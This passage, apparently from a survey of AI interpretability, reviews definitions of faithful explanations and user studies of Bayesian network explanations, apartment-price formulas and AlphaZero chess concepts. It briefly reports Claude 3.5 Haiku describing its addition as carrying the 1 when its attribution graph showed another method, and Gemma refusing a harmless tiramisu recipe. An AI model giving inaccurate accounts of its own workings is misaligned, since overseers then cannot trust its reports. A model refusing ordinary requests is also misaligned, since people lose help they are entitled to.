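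The same difficulty affects a definition by Barbiero and colleagues in which a person takes the algorithm's place. A model is interpretable to a user if, when its inputs are translated into the user's terms, the user always draws the same conclusion as the model, translated into those terms. By this definition, interpretability depends on the user and comes in degrees, since the conclusions may agree on only some inputs. It also makes every function interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and user. Barbiero and colleagues therefore add the requirement, described earlier, that a translated symbol must apply to the same objects as the original. Checking agreement directly is infeasible for most models, since even a picture of 100 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions.

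### The same steps or only the same answers

An explanation can predict all of a model's answers and still be wrong about how the model reaches them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. That procedure gives the model's answer, 95, but the attribution graph showed a different method.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, base their definition on the difference between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer, on a given range of inputs. They want explanations detailed enough that someone could turn them into a working program, with each step at an identifiable place in the network.

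This definition rules out the carried 1, but it still has the problem that Sutter and colleagues described. The steps of an explanation are statements such as "the sum ends in 5", whereas activations are lists of numbers. Somebody has to decide when the two match, and a sufficiently flexible translation can make nearly anything match.

Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee that a person can understand the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression, because a good explanation is a shorter description from which many observations can be recovered. But they note that a zip file is also shorter than the original and no easier to understand. Although they believe that networks contain explanations, they treat it as a conjecture that networks which generalise well have learned algorithms people can understand. They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism,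 and argue that attempts to explain networks from the inside can succeed only if it is true.

### Explanations for a purpose

All these definitions describe a property that an explanation has regardless of what people use it for. Other researchers think this is a mistake. According to Joshi and colleagues, these researchers treat interpretability as relative to a purpose and judge it by its results in use, instead of looking for a fixed set of concepts. Joshi and colleagues compare this view with causal definitions and trace it to work by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, by Zachary Lipton and by Tim Miller. The philosopher Maya Krishnan went further in "Against Interpretability" (2020), arguing that people often want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as avoiding discrimination, which they may be able to achieve without it.

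The invented bank shows both the strength and the limits of her argument. A regulator who wants to know whether the bank discriminates doesn't need to understand its procedure, because matched applications from men and women with good credit would reveal the discrimination at once. But Alice wants to know why the bank rejected her. Changing the gender on her application wouldn't change the decision, so only an account of what happens inside the bank can answer her question.

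The purpose of an explanation matters even in formal work on Bayesian networks. Yuan and colleagues observe that a doctor explaining a patient's symptoms may want to know which disease caused them or which risk factors led to the disease. Their score can't determine which question to answer, so they leave that choice to whoever marks the target nodes.

In 2025, some researchers who study the insides of neural networks also moved in this direction, calling their approach "pragmatic interpretability". Joshi and colleagues describe it as improving methods against measurable proxies, which are tests that stand in for what one really wants, instead of treating an understanding of the model's internals as the goal. For example, a researcher might judge a method by how often it helps to detect a planted secret rather than by whether its features have convincing names. This avoids the question of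 whether a node matches a human concept. If steering an unnamed direction stops a model from giving dangerous instructions, the lack of a name may seem unimportant.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy may not carry over to new cases. They cite research in which removing a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit proved unreliable when the inputs changed. The invented direction that tracked weapons predicted refusal perfectly on its test set, but a filter based on it would let through a request for poison. A researcher who knew that the direction stood for weapons would expect this failure.

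A pragmatist could correctly answer that the test was too narrow and that a better one would include poisons. But someone must first think to include them, and knowing what a variable stands for is one of the main ways to decide which new cases are worth testing. Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state exactly which quantity they are measuring, which interventions they allow and which alternative explanations their evidence leaves open. They see this as a complement to pragmatic work because it helps to predict when success on a proxy will last. However, the guarantees of their approach rest on assumptions about the data that may not hold when people use the model.

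### Four demands that conflict

Together, these accounts define a useful explanation as one that is faithful to the model, understandable to the person receiving it, short enough to use and sufficient for the decision at hand. An explanation can meet all four criteria in very simple cases, but in most others, improving it in one respect makes it worse in another.

In the wet lawn example, brevity conflicts with sufficiency. The most relevant explanation is "it rained", which leaves out the sprinkler. Suppose the gardener suspects a faulty timer and wants to know whether the sprinkler ran in the night. Seeing the wet grass raises the probability that it did from 0.3 to 0.43. If the gardener takes "it rained" as a fact, the probability drops to 0.19, and the timer may go unchecked. For this decision, the 0.43 probability that the sprinkler ran is more useful than the formally best explanation.

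Faithfulness and intelligibility conflict when a node matches no familiar concept. For example, the hidden node in the tuberculosis network combined two very different groups of patients. A one-word label would be easy to remember but wrong for one of the groups, while an accurate label would have to list ages, birthplaces and HIV results for both.

Several explanations of the same output can each be best for somebody, as the sum 36 + 59 shows.

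| Explanation of the answer 95 | Does it match the computation? | Can a person follow it? | What it is enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights and activations | Exactly | No | Repeating the calculation |
| One path estimated the size of the sum and another found its last digit | Largely, but it doesn't predict every intervention | Yes | Expecting which kinds of errors go together |
| The model added the ones and carried the 1 | Not according to the graph | Yes | Teaching a child to add |
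| 36 and 59 make 95 | It doesn't describe the computation | Yes | Accepting the answer |

Someone who only wants the right total can check it in a few seconds and doesn't need the first three rows. An auditor who wants to know whether the model's account of its own methods is honest needs the second row, but the third row would mislead them.

How intelligible an explanation must be also depends on the decision. An engineer who needs to switch off one faulty behaviour immediately may only need to know that it stops when X3 is set to zero. If the repair has to keep working on untested inputs, the meaning of X3 matters too. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for an infection can't use X3 until somebody has shown that it represents an infection.

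## Trials of explanations with users

A doctor who knows what every node in a network stands for may still not be able to follow how the network reached its answer. Two small studies looked at this problem in hand-built networks whose nodes all had ordinary names.

### Four explanations of a homicide case

Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, showed 20 people from various professions a Bayesian network about a homicide. Eight had never heard of Bayesian networks, and only three claimed basic knowledge of them. Besides the network itself, they saw explanations of it from four methods:

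- a tree of arguments leading from the evidence to the conclusion
- scenarios, which are short stories of what might have happened, with the support that the evidence gives to each
- a table with three levels of detail about which evidence matters and which nodes it affects on the way
- English sentences describing the most probable explanation.

The participants said in their own words what each explanation told them. Twelve reached a conclusion from the scenarios without doubts, while 13 could not reach one from the table. But when Butz and colleagues asked what gave the most insight, 11 people chose the plain network, four chose the scenarios and three chose the sentences. The explanations had introduced new terms and symbols that needed explaining. Participants often asked what the arrows, colours and percentages meant, and some could not tell "infinite" from "certain" in the tree.

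The scenarios had an advantage, because the homicide network came from the researchers who invented the scenario method. Butz and colleagues recorded only whether people thought they understood, not whether their conclusions were right.

### Following evidence through a medical network

In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024) tried to describe the path that evidence takes through a network. One of them was Ehud Reiter, who had called Bayesian networks transparent but not intuitive. In their main example, which uses a small textbook network about lung disease, a patient has an abnormal X-ray but no tuberculosis. According to the explanation, the X-ray makes the node "Tuberculosis or Cancer" much more likely to be true, and because the patient doesn't have tuberculosis, lung cancer becomes much more likely too.

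The labels matter a great deal in such a text. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) works through the same case, but labels what appears to be the same node "the patient has a lung disease". Bronchitis is also a lung disease, and it has a separate node in the network. The looser label doesn't change the calculation, but it could lead a reader to wrongly take the X-ray as evidence of bronchitis.

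The method also has to determine when two pieces of evidence belong in one argument. Suppose a lamp lights only if two switches are both on, and each is independently on half the time. The odds that the lamp is lit start at 1 to 3. Learning that one switch is on triples them, making them 1 to 1. Treating the switches as separate arguments would triple the odds twice, giving 3 to 1, or 75%, although the lamp is certain to be lit when both are on. The method therefore presents the two switches together.

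These arguments only approximate the network's reasoning. On seven networks of 5 to 37 nodes, the probabilities they implied differed from those of a standard inference method by 0.07 to 0.14 on average, though ranking cases by either set of probabilities gave nearly the same order. The method for producing the arguments also becomes slow on large networks, and Sevilla and colleagues recommend it for networks of around 20 nodes.

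They tested it on 25 people who worked in computing and engineering, only two of whom were experienced users of Bayesian networks. Each person saw two of three medical cases, with three explanations of each. One explanation gave only the probabilities before and after the evidence. Another, closely related to the table in the homicide study, sorted the evidence into items that supported the change and items that didn't. The researchers excluded four people who misunderstood the task or rushed through it.

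| Explanation | Easy to follow (out of 5) | Helped people understand how and why the probability changed (out of 5) | Votes for the most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities before and after | 3.63 | 3.24 | 9 |
| Evidence for and against | 2.93 | 3.15 | 5 |
| Path of the evidence | 3.83 | 4.10 | 27 |

Participants rated the path of the evidence clearly highest for understanding, but they didn't find it significantly easier to follow than the bare probabilities. Some complained that it gave too much detail. The votes are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because 21 people cast 41 of them. As in the homicide study, the scores measure how well people felt they understood. Nobody had to predict what the network would do with another patient, and nobody took part as a doctor.

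### Seeing the formula behind a price

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured what people did with a model instead of asking how well they understood it. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. One version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and another used these two inputs and six more, such as the distance to the subway. Some people could see the formula, and others saw only its predictions. The two versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

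The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that had no model. After practising on ten apartments, people with a model went through 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

Seeing the model's formula helped people predict its output only when the formula was short. People shown the two-input formula predicted it best, and those shown the eight-input formula did worse than those shown no formula.

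Seeing the formula didn't make people rely on the model more. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than its users, so they would have done better by copying it. But people who saw the short formula changed the model's predictions about as much as people whose model used a long, hidden formula. They reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

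The last two apartments tested whether people could catch mistakes. One was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high and 750 new participants, gave the same result.

In a third experiment, people priced all the apartments on their own before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

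weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who raises their estimate from $800,000 to $900,000 after seeing a prediction of $1,200,000 has a weight of advice of 0.25. The average weight of advice was about the same whether people saw the short formula or had the long one hidden. This time, seeing the formula did not make people worse at correcting mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked at each apartment for themselves.

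The fourth experiment tested this idea by warning some people that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the formula were again worse at correcting its mistakes. The warning led people to make larger corrections whether or not they saw the formula, and the difference between those two groups was no longer significant. This supports the researchers' explanation that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment.

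"Number of bathrooms" is about as well grounded as a variable can be, so unfamiliar nodes can't explain these failures. The visible formula could also reveal faults. The researchers had found the model's weakness by reading the formula and noticing how much it added for a bathroom, much as a reader of the green-pixel program could foresee that it would miss bare trees. But the researchers were looking for a fault, while the participants were trying to price one apartment after another.

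The experiments used one kind of model and one task, and the participants were members of the public. Doctors or engineers who use a model every day might learn to read it faster.

### Teaching grandmasters an unnamed concept

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in the chess program's neural network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for unnamed concepts that people did not already have, and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

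When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations and uses its network to judge them. The researchers extracted concepts in four steps.

1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late in training.
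2. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered. They looked for a direction v in the network's activations that was stronger in the chosen continuation at every step t, so that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations in the better and worse continuations. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Of all the directions that met these conditions, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which favours directions that use few units.
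3. They tested whether each concept was teachable. They found other positions that met the same conditions and trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of them. This student had agreed with the final version's move less than 20% of the time. They then tested it on positions it had not seen, and compared the results with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
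4. They tested for novelty by rebuilding each direction from patterns of activation, taken first from AlphaZero's games and then from human games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently rebuilt it more accurately. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Fewer than 2% of candidates pass both filters. The novelty score compares patterns of activation, so some player may already have had an idea that counts as "novel". Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of the concepts combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.

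The four participants were the grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers had randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or last stage, and they never named or described the concepts to the players.

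| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing the solutions | Correct on new puzzles afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The players' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which doesn't match its counts.

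In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, but without Black's pawn move White would be losing. Another puzzle for the same concept involved pushing a pawn in front of White's king, which players normally avoid. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, then two of four new ones after seeing the solutions.

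Schut and colleagues could describe the concept only loosely, as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims while improving one's own pieces. They admitted that it may not be clear what exactly the puzzles have in common. The study therefore suggests that people can learn to use an unnamed variable from a few examples, even when the teachers can't define it. But without a definition, it is hard to check whether a player learned that variable or only something related.

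When Schut and colleagues taught an earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared examples of a concept with random positions, but they had no such control group for the grandmasters. This makes it harder to rule out that the grandmasters simply learned to look for strange moves, or improved with practice. The researchers raise the first possibility but think it less likely with such experienced players, who look for unusual ideas anyway.

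The sample is also very small, and the new puzzles may have been easier by chance. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is much less certain than it appears. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

The scoring may also have missed some learning. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) reported in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper, that players in the final stage often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another, and this was scored as wrong. One player found the right move before the lesson but missed a related idea afterwards. The player rejected a pawn advance because it seemed to let Black keep extra material, while AlphaZero gave more weight to space than to material.

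### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters could discuss a concept only by pointing to positions. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for such concepts. They argue that a familiar word encourages people to assume the model's concept is the same as theirs. Researchers who find a unit that tracks sentiment could call its variable "sentiment-M" (M for machine) as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept. This is close to McDermott's suggestion of calling a loop G0034, except that people are supposed to learn what the new word means.

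Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description in existing words might replace a new word, but they argue that people would struggle if they had to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". A short word can also combine with others, as in "houseboat".

Researchers tested the idea by adding a word to the vocabulary of the language model Gemma. They trained only the list of numbers that represents the word, so that prompts containing it would make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. The word takes part in the model's calculation, unlike the label on a Bayesian network's node.

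Two of the words expressed human concepts to the model. The first replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. The ordinary model never met the length requirements in the test, but with the new word it met them much more often. The second was used to request variety. When the ordinary model repeatedly guessed a number from 1 to 9, it chose 5 or 7 so often that it had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number within 100 guesses. Random guessing has a 69% chance within ten guesses. The new word made the model's guesses much more varied.

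A third word worked in the other direction, capturing the model's own idea of a good answer. The researchers had Gemma score its answers and trained the word on those with the highest and lowest scores. Gemma wrote an enthusiastic recipe when they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, but refused to write one that was "extremely not" good, as if the recipe were dangerous. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores. On average, it gave 3.8 out of 5 to the answers requested as "extremely" good and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not" good.

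These experiments show that a new word can change what a model writes and that people can combine it with ordinary words. They don't test whether people learn what the word means. The word's numbers encode whatever separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones, which may include differences that nobody intended. A test of human learning could resemble the chess study, with people seeing examples of answers written with the new word and then trying to recognise other answers written with it.

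### Why success on one measure may not carry over

These trials all concern whether people understand a model, but they measured different quantities, or "estimands", as Joshi and colleagues call them.

| What the trial measured | How | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of understanding (Butz and colleagues, Sevilla and colleagues) | Ratings and comments | Whether the person's conclusion is correct |
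| Prediction of the model (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | Guesses at its output | Whether the person would notice a wrong output |
| Trust (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | Stated confidence, and how closely people followed the model | Whether the model deserved it |
| Accuracy (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | Distance from the actual price | Whether the person understood the model or only copied it |
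| Error detection (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | Corrections to an inflated price | Whether the person knows why the model failed |
| Use of a concept (Schut and colleagues) | Moves that match AlphaZero's | Whether the person learned that concept or a related habit |

Predicting a model's output and catching its errors can even conflict. To predict the model's price for the apartment with three bathrooms, a person had to apply the formula and ignore the odd layout, but had to notice that layout to correct the price. People who couldn't see the formula seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the layout, so they guessed a lower price than the model gave. They were wrong about the model but had a better idea of what the apartment was worth.

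Trusting a model improves people's accuracy only when the model predicts better than they do. On ordinary apartments, people who had a model made smaller errors than those who didn't. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, they made larger errors, because the model's high price pulled their estimates up. An explanation that increased trust in every prediction would therefore improve estimates for ordinary apartments but worsen them for unusual ones like this.

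A clear explanation of a Bayesian network's reasoning has the same limitation. Suppose the lung network's table greatly overstated how often cancer causes an abnormal X-ray. An explanation tracing the path from the X-ray to the diagnosis would be just as clear, and people could truthfully say that it helped them understand why the probability had changed. Researchers could measure error detection by putting a wrong entry in a table and testing whether doctors who read the explanation find the error more often than doctors who see only the probabilities.
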